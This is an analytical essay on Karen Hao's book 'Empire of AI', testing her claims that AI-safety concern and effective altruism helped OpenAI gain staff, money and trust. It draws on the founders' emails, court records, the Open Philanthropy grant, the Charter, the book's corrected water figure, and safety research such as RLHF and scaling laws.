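# Karen Hao's "Empire of AI" on AI safety, effective altruism and the rise of OpenAI

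## What does "Empire of AI" argue about AI safety and effective altruism?

*Empire of AI: Dreams and Nightmares in Sam Altman's OpenAI*, published by Penguin Press in May 2025, is a non-fiction book by the journalist Karen Hao about OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. It argues that the companies building the largest AI systems have come to behave like colonial empires. Part of the argument concerns people who fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In Hao's account, OpenAI's promise to build the technology safely for everyone helped it gather staff, money and power, and some of the people who most feared an AI race helped start it.

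OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks, but OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other OpenAI employees left after falling out with Altman, partly over safety, and in 2021 they announced a rival company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Hao mostly uses "AI safety" to mean research and advocacy aimed at preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. The gravest would be an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent destruction of humanity's future.

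### Sources and reception

Hao studied mechanical engineering at MIT and worked briefly at a technology startup before she became a reporter. In 2019 she spent three days inside OpenAI for *MIT Technology Review*. She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, that one of her first questions was why anyone should spend billions of dollars on this particular problem. She said Greg Brockman, then the chief technology officer, paused for around 12 seconds. Her 2020 profile described a laboratory that claimed to be open but was secretive. OpenAI refused to speak to her for the next three years.

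The book draws on about 300 interviews with some 260 people, according to *Decolonizing the Future* (Hendrix, 2025). About 90 of those people were current or former OpenAI staff, and about 40 more came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the data-labelling firm Scale AI. Hao also had company memos and internal Slack messages. OpenAI did not cooperate. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) reports that the company invited her to interview employees at its headquarters and then withdrew the invitation. Altman would not talk to her, and he criticised the book on social media.

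*Empire of AI* won the National Book Critics Circle award for nonfiction for 2025 and the New York Public Library's Helen Bernstein award for journalism in 2026. In *The Nation*, Deck found the book's imperial thesis compelling but "often relegated to the background" while Hao told the boardroom story.

### Why an empire needs a mission

In a passage reprinted on the Whiting Foundation's *Karen Hao* page, Hao writes that colonial empires took resources that were not theirs, exploited the people they subjugated, presented this as progress, and pointed to rival empires as the reason they could not stop. She told The Intercept (2026) that the AI industry resembles these empires in four ways. The companies train models on writing, art and personal data without paying for them. They rely on workers in places such as Kenya and Venezuela who label data for a couple of dollars a day. They employ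 or fund most AI researchers, and so shape what the public learns about the technology's limits. They also tell a story in which a good empire has to beat an evil one, because the winner will determine whether AI leads to utopia or hell.

Hao links AI safety to the rivalry between empires. She argues that an empire must appear morally better than its competitors to justify what it takes. The British said they were better than the Dutch, she told Hendrix, and the French said they were better than the British. This is why the book treats each AI company as a separate empire, whereas her earlier articles treated the whole industry as one. OpenAI first presented itself as the alternative to Google, which owned the AGI laboratory DeepMind, and Silicon Valley now mostly casts China as the villain. The claim to be morally better becomes far more powerful when the danger threatens everybody. If AGI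 in the wrong hands could end the world, the right people must build it first, and using almost any amount of data, electricity and money starts to seem justified.

In chapter 18, "A Formula for Empire", Hao argues that OpenAI's mission has become a way to build an empire, though she allows that it "may have begun as a sincere stroke of idealism". Tom Johnson, a technical writer, quotes the key passages in I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'*. Hao says the mission has attracted capital, as well as talent by rallying people around a grand ambition. She adds that it has stayed so vague that whoever is in charge can reinterpret it to direct the talent and capital as they like, as Napoleon reinterpreted the motto of the French Revolution.

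She shows year by year how OpenAI reinterpreted its vague mission. In 2015 the mission meant a nonprofit that published its research and had no need to earn a return. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to his co-founders that it was "totally OK to not share the science". By 2019 the mission meant a company with capped profits. In 2020 it meant keeping the model closed and offering access through a software interface, and in 2022 it meant releasing ChatGPT as fast as possible. In 2024 Altman wrote that a key part of the mission was putting capable tools in people's hands "for free (or at a great price)". Hao told The Intercept that the term AGI is just as vague. Altman describes it to consumers as a wonderful digital assistant and to Congress as a cure for cancer and an end to poverty, while OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined it by a sum of money, $100 billion.

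The sequence shows that the mission ruled out very little, but it doesn't prove a scheme. A laboratory will also rewrite its plans when it discovers that its research costs vastly more than it expected. Johnson makes roughly this point, saying that the altruistic aims were there at the start and then the computing bills arrived.

Hao concedes that the word "empire" doesn't fit completely. In a passage that Democracy Now! read on air, she writes that the AI companies "are not engaged in the same overt violence and brutality" as the colonial powers. Johnson adds that the companies have no armies and must obey national laws, and that Hao draws only one historical parallel in any detail, with the British East India Company. These are fair criticisms of the title, but they weaken the argument about safety less, because it needs only the claim that a noble and elastic mission can make an organisation's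 power seem justified to its staff, its funders and governments. This is usually called legitimation, and it can happen without anybody intending it. But hospitals and universities also have noble, elastic missions. Judging whether OpenAI's mission helped it unusually requires a history of who joined, who funded it and who was persuaded, which the analogy with empire doesn't provide.

### Effective altruism in "Gods and Demons"

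Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Hao sharply criticizes it in chapter 10, *Gods and Demons*. She writes that EA came from Britain to San Francisco and "made for the perfect Silicon Valley ideology" because it promised a better world through rigorous logic, preferred the far future to the present, and embraced capitalism and libertarianism in the name of morality.

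She is referring to expected value, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how good or bad it would be. Her example is a 2013 paper by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, on whether an idealistic graduate should work for a charity or get rich and donate. Suppose the rich graduate can fund two charity workers, each at a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one the graduate would otherwise have joined. If the graduate's own charity job would do one unit of good, the donations do 20. Suppose also that half of the good done in that job would have happened anyway. The job then adds only half a unit, so getting rich is 40 times better. MacAskill considered the estimate conservative, but Hao calls its inputs arbitrary.

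Effective altruists choose causes in the same spirit, looking for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. In 2018, MacAskill named three: global health, factory farming and existential risks, including rogue AI. Hao writes that because extinction would eliminate all the value the future might have held, the expected loss is enormous "no matter how improbable" the event. Some effective altruists worry about AI for this reason, but many simply think the danger is fairly likely. Her description of the ideology has a second weakness, because two of the three causes, global health and factory farming, are present-day problems and not typical libertarian causes.

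Hao's account of the movement's money and people is better supported. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna paid for much of the movement's work through the funder Open Philanthropy. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, later became a funder too. Funding for EA-backed AI safety research passed $100 million in both 2021 and 2022, after averaging less than half that a year over the previous seven years. Online forums encouraged believers to take jobs at the leading AI companies, especially those that seemed to need more watchdogs, and the newcomers staffed Anthropic and refilled OpenAI's safety teams. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sent Bankman-Fried to prison for fraud. Many people in technology dropped the EA label but kept the friendships, the vocabulary and the concern about AI.

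A counter-movement, effective accelerationism, grew out of a joke mocking EA and made the fastest possible progress a moral duty. Hao calls the two sides Doomers, who expect AGI to bring catastrophe, and Boomers, who expect it to bring abundance. She writes that both were "preaching from the same bible". Both treated AGI as more or less inevitable, focused on the long term, and claimed the moral authority to keep AI development in the hands of their own people.

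### Altman's motives and the believers' effects

Hao describes Altman differently from the believers around him, and at least sometimes makes a claim about his motives. In Democracy Now!'s *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push*, she says that he could not match Google's money or its head start, so he "identified a mission" that would attract recruits and goodwill. She points to a 2013 blog post in which he quoted the line "The most successful people build religions" and reflected that the best way to build a religion was to build a company.

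Hao is more careful in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. When asked whether Altman had fallen for his own marketing, she said it was "really hard to figure out" whether he holds his stated beliefs or merely finds them useful. By Johnson's account, none of the more than 90 people Hao interviewed about OpenAI could say for certain what Altman thinks. Her more careful view is preferable, because a blog post written two years before the company existed is weak evidence of a plan.

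Hao takes the sincerity of the Doomers inside OpenAI for granted and makes a claim about the effect of their work. She writes in *Gods and Demons* that several of the things that made the company successful began as AI safety projects, and that many Doomers came to feel Altman was co-opting their work and twisting it into the opposite of what they had intended. This is hard to reconcile with the "same bible" line, since people who feel their work was taken from them are not obviously partners in the enterprise. But it fits the formula well, because sincere people are much better than cynics would be at making an institution look trustworthy.

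Hao also doesn't think that replacing Altman with somebody nicer would help. She told Cadwalladr that the problem is structural, because a few people make decisions for billions who have no formal way to hold them to account. That applies to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI, however conscientious its founders may be.

### Is belief in AGI a kind of faith?

Much of this depends on the premise that the expectation of AGI is "quasi-religious". Hao defended that premise in the 2025 Democracy Now! interview, rebroadcast in July 2026. She said there is no scientific evidence that anyone can develop AGI, so the conviction that it is coming soon rests purely on belief. She added that OpenAI adopted the goal when most scientists looked down on the term, and recruited from a small group of self-declared believers. When she pressed believers to explain how AGI would lead to utopia or to doom, they could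 not. One Boomer told her that everything would become perfect. When she asked how AGI would feed people who have no food today, he suggested cash payouts but did not know who would pay them. She also told Scientific American that scientists do not agree on what intelligence is, and cited an unnamed survey in which roughly three-quarters of long-standing AI researchers outside industry doubted that the field was on a path to AGI.

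The Boomer's answers show that he had not thought about distribution, but they don't show whether the machine is possible. In the same interview, Hao explains the Doomers' reasoning rather well. They hold that human intelligence is a form of computation, so enough data and computing power will reproduce it. They expect digital minds to pull ahead soon after that, because such minds could share what they learn without losing information as people do in conversation. They add that no species has ever ruled over a more capable one. A reader may reject any of these steps, and the sketch leaves out the usual reason for expecting hostility, which is that nobody knows how to give a powerful system reliably good goals. Still, the Doomers are making an argument with premises that evidence could weaken.

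Some of that evidence is now measurable. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, shortly before Hao's book came out, the figure was about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

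Interpreting that result doesn't require a theory of intelligence, just as timing a runner doesn't require a theory of fitness. It shows much about how far and how fast AI ability has grown, mainly in software. People who expect machines to do most skilled work before long are extrapolating from a trend. The extrapolation could fail, but it rests on evidence rather than faith, and a survey from 2025 is old evidence against it. OpenAI's definition of AGI can be tested in the same rough way. Hao herself treats it as concrete when she argues, in the same interview, that the company is setting out to automate people's jobs.

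The measurements don't settle whether AI will ever threaten human survival. Even for a model that can do 27 hours of programming, that depends on what such systems try to do and how well people can control them. Hao told Scientific American that she does not believe AI will develop agency of its own, and time-horizon charts don't disprove that. The measurements also don't settle who should own the technology or decide where the data centres go. Her political argument could be entirely right even if AGI arrived next year, and it might then be more urgent.

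The religious description also partly fits how people behaved. Hao twice describes company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy of a deceitful superintelligence. Such behavior can be cultish even if the belief behind it is reasonable.

### Do Doomers and Boomers want the same thing?

The claim about a shared bible is strongest as a claim about history. The podcast episode *The AI Doomers* also traces doomers and accelerationists to a common origin. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known Doomer, set out as a young man to build a superintelligence before he decided that it would probably kill everyone. Both camps do assume that AGI is possible and may be near.

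In the Democracy Now! interview, Hao says that because both sides think AGI is coming, both conclude that they must be the ones to control it. This describes the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic quite well, but not Yudkowsky, who called in 2023 for governments to shut down large AI training runs everywhere, or his colleague Nate Soares. Their joint book of September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues for an international halt that would also apply to developers who agree with them. A worldwide ban is arguably a bid for control too, though governments would hold that power, and its purpose would be to stop AGI development.

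In *Gods and Demons*, Hao acknowledges that some members of the safety community favour "slamming the brakes", and in the same sentence she gives Amodei's view, which was to speed up development while holding back adoption. The same label covers both positions, though they recommend opposite things. The "same bible" line works as a criticism of Doomers who build AI, but it overreaches as a description of everyone who fears it.

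Later critics have taken the point further. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk all called for a slowdown, citing existential risk. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, replied that whatever the executives believed, such talk was a convenient way to avoid the harms AI already does. Hao's argument is similar, and neither depends on anyone lying. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, makes the stronger claim that the industry itself imposed the extinction story. The chronology counts against this, because Yudkowsky was gathering people around the danger in the early 2000s, well before OpenAI existed, and on Hao's telling the company adopted a belief that others already held.

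### The water figure

The best-known error in the book concerns a Google data centre's water use, not OpenAI. In chapter 12 Hao wrote that a data centre Google proposed for Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population. In November 2025 Andy Masley, then director of the group Effective Altruism DC, calculated that her numbers implied each resident used less than a fifth of a litre a day. The average Chilean buys about 180 litres a day, according to Masley (2025).

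The cause was a government document that labelled figures in cubic metres as litres. In December, Hao (2025) published a corrected calculation. Google's filing allowed for 169 litres a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year, and residents had used about 5.10 billion, so the ratio is 1.045, not a thousand. She also changed a sentence on AI's worldwide water use that had presented water withdrawn from rivers and reservoirs as water consumed. The study she cited estimated consumption at roughly a tenth of withdrawals.

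The 169 litres is a permitted maximum. A Google site in Oregon used about a fifth of its permit, so Masley thinks the real ratio would have been nearer 0.22. Hao considers any such downward adjustment speculative and notes that companies sometimes ask for more water after building. Molly Taft, in a WIRED story that Undark (2025) republished, pointed out that a single facility asking for more water than a town's residents use is still a serious matter in a drought. Google dropped the project after a Chilean court told it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the aquifer.

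Hao explained in a comment under Masley's post that the number had looked strange to her too. Her Chilean collaborator asked the water agency whether it had mixed up its units, but the agency never replied. They then checked with local journalists and organisations who had followed the dispute, and she printed the figure after they corroborated it. Hao was right to question the units, but she accepted other people's agreement in place of an answer from the agency. She has since taken full responsibility, and Masley has praised the way she handled the correction.

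This is a reason to check her other figures, especially the startling ones. It is not direct evidence about the OpenAI chapters, which rest on testimony, memos and messages, where any mistakes would be of a different kind. Sources who share a grievance may confirm one another's version of events, and OpenAI's refusal to cooperate left Hao with one less safeguard against this. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist*, a biography of Altman that came out at almost the same time, is a partial check. Hagey had Altman's participation and drew on many of the same people, and reviewers found Hao's book darker.

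## Did concern about dangerous AI help OpenAI win money, staff and trust?

Court records offer a better check on Hao's account than a rival biography. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI, helped to fund it and left its board in February 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission, and the dispute made years of the founders' private emails public. The emails support Hao most firmly on hiring. They also support her on the early donations, but not on the billions that came later. On public trust, they are clearer evidence of the founders' aims than of their success.

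### Fear of AI and fear of Google

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far more capable than people might destroy them in pursuit of a badly chosen goal. The book alarmed Musk. His conversations with Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Larry Page of Google also alarmed him, according to SuperSummary's guide to *Empire of AI*, and he worried that Page did not take the risk seriously. That October Musk said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In February 2015 Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also recommended Bostrom's book.

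Hao suggests that Altman was echoing Musk's fears. The wording is close and the dates fit, but both men admired the same book and might well have sounded alike anyway. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk to say he had been wondering whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

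These emails are poor evidence of what Altman believed, because Musk was the person he had most reason to please. Altman's co-founders Sutskever and Brockman were also unsure of his motives. In September 2017 they asked him in writing, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They told him they had been unable to fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he was trying to maximise.

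Altman's advice in the June 2015 email about the timing of an open letter does look calculated. He and Musk had been discussing a letter on AI regulation, and Altman suggested waiting until the lab was under way. He could then release it with a message along the lines of "now that we are doing this", he had been thinking about the constraints the world needs. He was timing a public warning to suit a launch, but that doesn't mean he thought the warning was false. People can exploit a sincere warning, whether it is their own or someone else's. A company that makes smoke alarms profits from the fear of fire and chooses when to advertise, but fire is still a real danger. The emails are evidence only about whether the belief was useful to OpenAI, which is a separate question from whether it is true.

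Much of the fear in the emails is about who would control AGI, and it is usually directed at DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". When the founders discussed turning OpenAI into a company the following year, Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control. Sutskever and Brockman objected that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms would let him become the dictator. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026), Altman testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk said that maybe it should pass to his children.

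Musk broke off the talks and threatened to stop funding OpenAI. Making the argument about dictatorship therefore risked losing a major donor, which suggests it was not just marketing, although the people making it also stood to gain from limiting Musk's power. The argument fits Hao's story about good and evil empires well, since the founders feared Google in large part because it might win.

### Why a nonprofit?

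According to Hao, Altman chose a nonprofit with a grand mission because he could not compete with Google on capital. His testimony supports the premise that Google was hard to compete with. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports him saying that he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead that trying would be hopeless.

The emails are less clear about the motive. Altman suggested a nonprofit in his first message to Musk, with the stated purpose that the technology should belong "to the world". In the same sentence he promised the researchers "startup-like compensation". He didn't mention a shortage of capital, though he would hardly have needed to. Musk had doubts about using a nonprofit. In November 2015 he wrote, in an email that OpenAI has published, that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary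 American company. At the trial in 2026 he said of the nonprofit, "I deliberately chose this," and that he had done so for the public good.

The founders also wanted OpenAI to look well funded. When Brockman put $100 million in the draft launch announcement, Musk told him to use a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook. Musk proposed announcing a $1 billion commitment and promised to cover whatever others did not. OpenAI launched in December 2015 with that figure and its mission, and it needed both to be taken seriously.

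### Hiring with the moral high ground

The founders were frank about recruitment. Brockman wanted the announcement to appeal to the research community, "or at least the subset we want to hire". Musk wrote that the "whole point of this release is to attract top talent", and he also saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us". In their draft, the founders admitted that the pay was low compared with what others would offer, and hoped that the best people in the field would care most about the goal and the structure. In January 2016, Sutskever told his colleagues that OpenAI need not always share its science, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

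Concern about dangerous AI seems to have helped OpenAI recruit staff. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. He told Musk that everyone felt great and was saying that DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Some recruits passed up much higher pay. According to Brockman's salary notes from February 2016, the founding team received $275,000 a year plus some Y Combinator stock, while one member, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Wang reports that Sutskever testified he turned down $6 million a year at Google.

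These sacrifices were real but partial. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each, and according to its tax filing it paid Sutskever about $1.9 million in 2016. His stake in the company is now worth about $7 billion, although nobody could have counted on that in 2015. Recruits also had other reasons to join, such as the freedom to publish and the chance to work with Sutskever. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI still lost people, "but pretty much only on comp" (compensation).

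The same email contains the best single piece of evidence for Hao's argument. Under the heading "Moral high ground", Brockman called this "our biggest tool". He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" seen at other institutions, give governments advice they could trust, and be seen to provide a public good to researchers. Eight years later, Musk testified in court that being a nonprofit gave OpenAI "the moral high ground" and "sort of a halo effect", according to Michigan Public's *In court, Elon Musk accuses OpenAI of trying to 'have your cake'* (2026). Musk had a motive to say this because he was suing the company, whereas Brockman was writing privately and in OpenAI's interest.

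Brockman's email also shows a concern about safety that was both useful and apparently sincere. He listed safety work as a way to keep an advantage, but in the passage about it he wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race to the finish.

The evidence that the mission helped OpenAI hire is therefore strong, but the evidence that fear of catastrophe in particular helped is weaker. The draft opening of the launch announcement contains a promise to benefit humanity and to keep the power of AI from being concentrated in a few hands, but no mention of danger. That pitch would have appealed to many researchers who had never thought about extinction. The fear probably drew a smaller group who came to work on safety.

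### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the most important funder in effective altruism, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, paid over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director were to oversee safety and governance work. OpenAI had asked only about funding for safety research, but Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership and general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything.

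In its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant "hinges" on the partnership and not on what the money would buy. It expected that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to shape its approach and learn from it. It also hoped that association with a leading laboratory would raise the "profile and legitimacy of work to reduce AI risk".

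The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have been getting Open Philanthropy's endorsement as a safety venture. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Both sides may have got what they wanted. But Hoffman was inferring a motive from the size of the grant, and there is no sign in the founders' emails that the endorsement brought in a particular investor or recruit.

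Open Philanthropy disclosed its close personal ties to OpenAI's staff on the same page. Dario Amodei and the safety researcher Paul Christiano, both then at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. An outsider could fairly ask whether a funder with such ties would judge OpenAI impartially, though the ties don't make the stated reasons false.

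Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was 3 per cent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced, but most of that billion never arrived. Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million, according to the company's own count in Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). If the second figure includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied a little over a fifth of the donations, and it and Musk together supplied roughly half. Both gave largely out of concern about what advanced AI might do, so that concern paid for much of OpenAI's early work.

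Open Philanthropy, a donor worried about AI risk, may also have offered OpenAI money not to commercialise. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's who advised OpenAI, relayed Altman's account that Karnofsky was "irked" by the plan for a for-profit company and had perhaps offered a larger sum if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned a figure of $100 million. This account is third-hand, and Karnofsky had committed to nothing.

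The larger sums in Hao's account came later and mostly did not go to OpenAI. EA-backed funding passed $100 million a year in 2021 and 2022, but it paid for AI safety research rather than providing capital for OpenAI. In *Gods and Demons* Hao credits the jump largely to Open Philanthropy and Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, and takes the totals from Open Philanthropy's data and estimates by a member of the movement. Separately from these research grants, Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Any benefit to OpenAI from the research money was indirect, through a larger pool of people who wanted to work on safety.

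### Where the billions came from

Donations could not pay for what the founders had come to think AGI required. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI needed to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible and to increase its hardware spending exponentially every year. In December 2018 Musk told the others that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

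In a January 2018 email, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, and that those people had an "appetite for donations" and a "very large appetite for investments". He wrote this under "Fundraising" and put safety under "Moral high ground". His pitch to investors was that AGI might be near and that they could own part of it. Two months later Zilis reported that four or five large corporations were interested in an investment with capped returns and seemed willing "just for access reasons".

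In March 2019 OpenAI created its capped-profit company, explaining that it had not been able to raise enough as a nonprofit. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Its investment eventually reached $13 billion, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Open Philanthropy's grant equals about 0.2 per cent of Microsoft's total.

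Commercial promise is the simplest explanation for money on this scale. In 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million of computing for $10 million and asked for joint publicity in return, so the founders' reputation was already worth something to it. But the draft terms are about promoting Microsoft's cloud service to developers and include nothing about safety. The mission probably helped indirectly, since Microsoft was buying access to the work of a team that the mission had helped to assemble. That is a much weaker claim than saying that fear of AI raised the billions.

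### The Charter and the people who could enforce it

In April 2018, between Musk's departure from the board and the creation of the for-profit company, OpenAI published a Charter. In it, the organisation stated that its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity and committed to avoid uses of AI that harm people or unduly concentrate power. In the most unusual clause, it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

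OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to step aside for a value-aligned project, but it kept a good deal of discretion. It would judge which projects were value-aligned, and the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI has gone on competing with Anthropic, whose founders include some of the most safety-minded people it ever employed. The Charter also gives OpenAI a reason to race, saying that it must be at the cutting edge to be effective because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

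But the Charter was more than publicity. When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, it had them and its employees sign agreements that the Charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The Charter's public promises also gave outsiders a standard for judging OpenAI, which Hao used in her 2020 profile.

Musk's trial against OpenAI ended on 18 May 2026, when a nine-person jury found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure, as Goldman noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Sutskever had testified that nobody ever promised OpenAI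 would remain a nonprofit, and the verdict does not establish whether he was right. Musk said he would appeal, according to PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

State officials achieved more. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI abandoned a plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. When it restructured that October, both officials set conditions, including a requirement that directors consider only the mission when deciding matters of safety and security. An ordinary startup would not have faced such conditions, because the officials' leverage came mainly from charity law. The Charter alone would have given them much less. The nonprofit form had helped OpenAI's reputation, but it also carried legal obligations, so the company couldn't simply drop it when it wanted more capital.

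### Altman before the Senate

Brockman had hoped in 2018 that governments would trust OpenAI's advice more than other companies'. Altman had a chance to give such advice on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, when he testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. He said his worst fear was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He proposed safety standards, independent audits and a federal agency to license the most capable models.

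Altman charmed the senators. Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. When John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money, Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry who testified beside him, told the senators that Altman's sincerity was apparent in person, though Marcus later became one of his harshest critics. Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, suggested to Hao that warning Congress had protected Altman because people saw him as a prophet, and Hao agreed.

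Altman was milder about extinction that day than he had been on his blog. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind. Altman talked about jobs in reply and passed up an excellent chance to warn of extinction, which suggests that he wasn't using that fear to win over the Senate. Two weeks later, however, he signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

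There is good evidence that the warnings earned Altman goodwill at the hearing, but only weak evidence that this goodwill changed policy. Congress never created the agency, but it had also done little to regulate social media companies, whose executives had far less goodwill. Altman's critics suspected that he wanted licensing because it would burden smaller competitors. That is possible, but he didn't press for it for long. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before releasing powerful AI would be disastrous for America's lead.

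## Did safety researchers speed up larger models and the race between companies?

Hao's more serious charge is that safety researchers improved OpenAI's models, and so helped create the products that companies now race to improve. Warnings about AI, by comparison, can win a company prestige without improving its models. In *Gods and Demons* she names three achievements that "had begun as AI safety projects": scaling laws, code generation and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The evidence is good for RLHF, mixed for scaling laws and thin for code generation.

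### Backflips and human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a score for how well it does. A video game comes with a score, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or giving helpful advice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the score with human judgement. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A separate neural network learned from these choices to give each clip a score, r, so that the chance of a person preferring clip 1 to clip 2 was e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). A clip that scores one point higher than the other should be preferred about 73 per cent of the time. The robot trained on the predicted scores while people kept comparing its latest attempts. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged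 robot could do repeated backflips.

Christiano and colleagues gave a safety motive in the paper's introduction. A machine pursuing a badly written score may do well on it without doing what anyone wanted, a problem they linked to the fears of Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They also wanted the method to be cheap. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same experiment. These two aims are hard to separate, because a machine that does what people want is both safer and easier to sell.

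Christiano wanted to use the method on language models, but a prototype in 2017 was too weak to pursue. A team under Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI safety researcher, completed a first version in 2019. Colleagues then adapted the method for OpenAI's commercial models, and in 2022 the company used it to train ChatGPT.

### Why bigger models looked like a safe bet

Amodei oversaw the 2017 project, and Hao reports that it drew him towards language models. In 2018 his colleague Alec Radford built GPT-1 by training a transformer to predict the next word in a text. Google researchers had introduced the transformer, a type of neural network, the year before. Amodei wanted a model that people could talk to about their values, but GPT-1 wasn't good enough for that. His safety researchers joined Radford in training larger models, which led to GPT-2 in February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters,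 the adjustable numbers inside a network. OpenAI held back the full version for about nine months because it feared misuse.

Amodei's researchers also measured how much size helped. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word. When they used computing power efficiently, loss was proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89).

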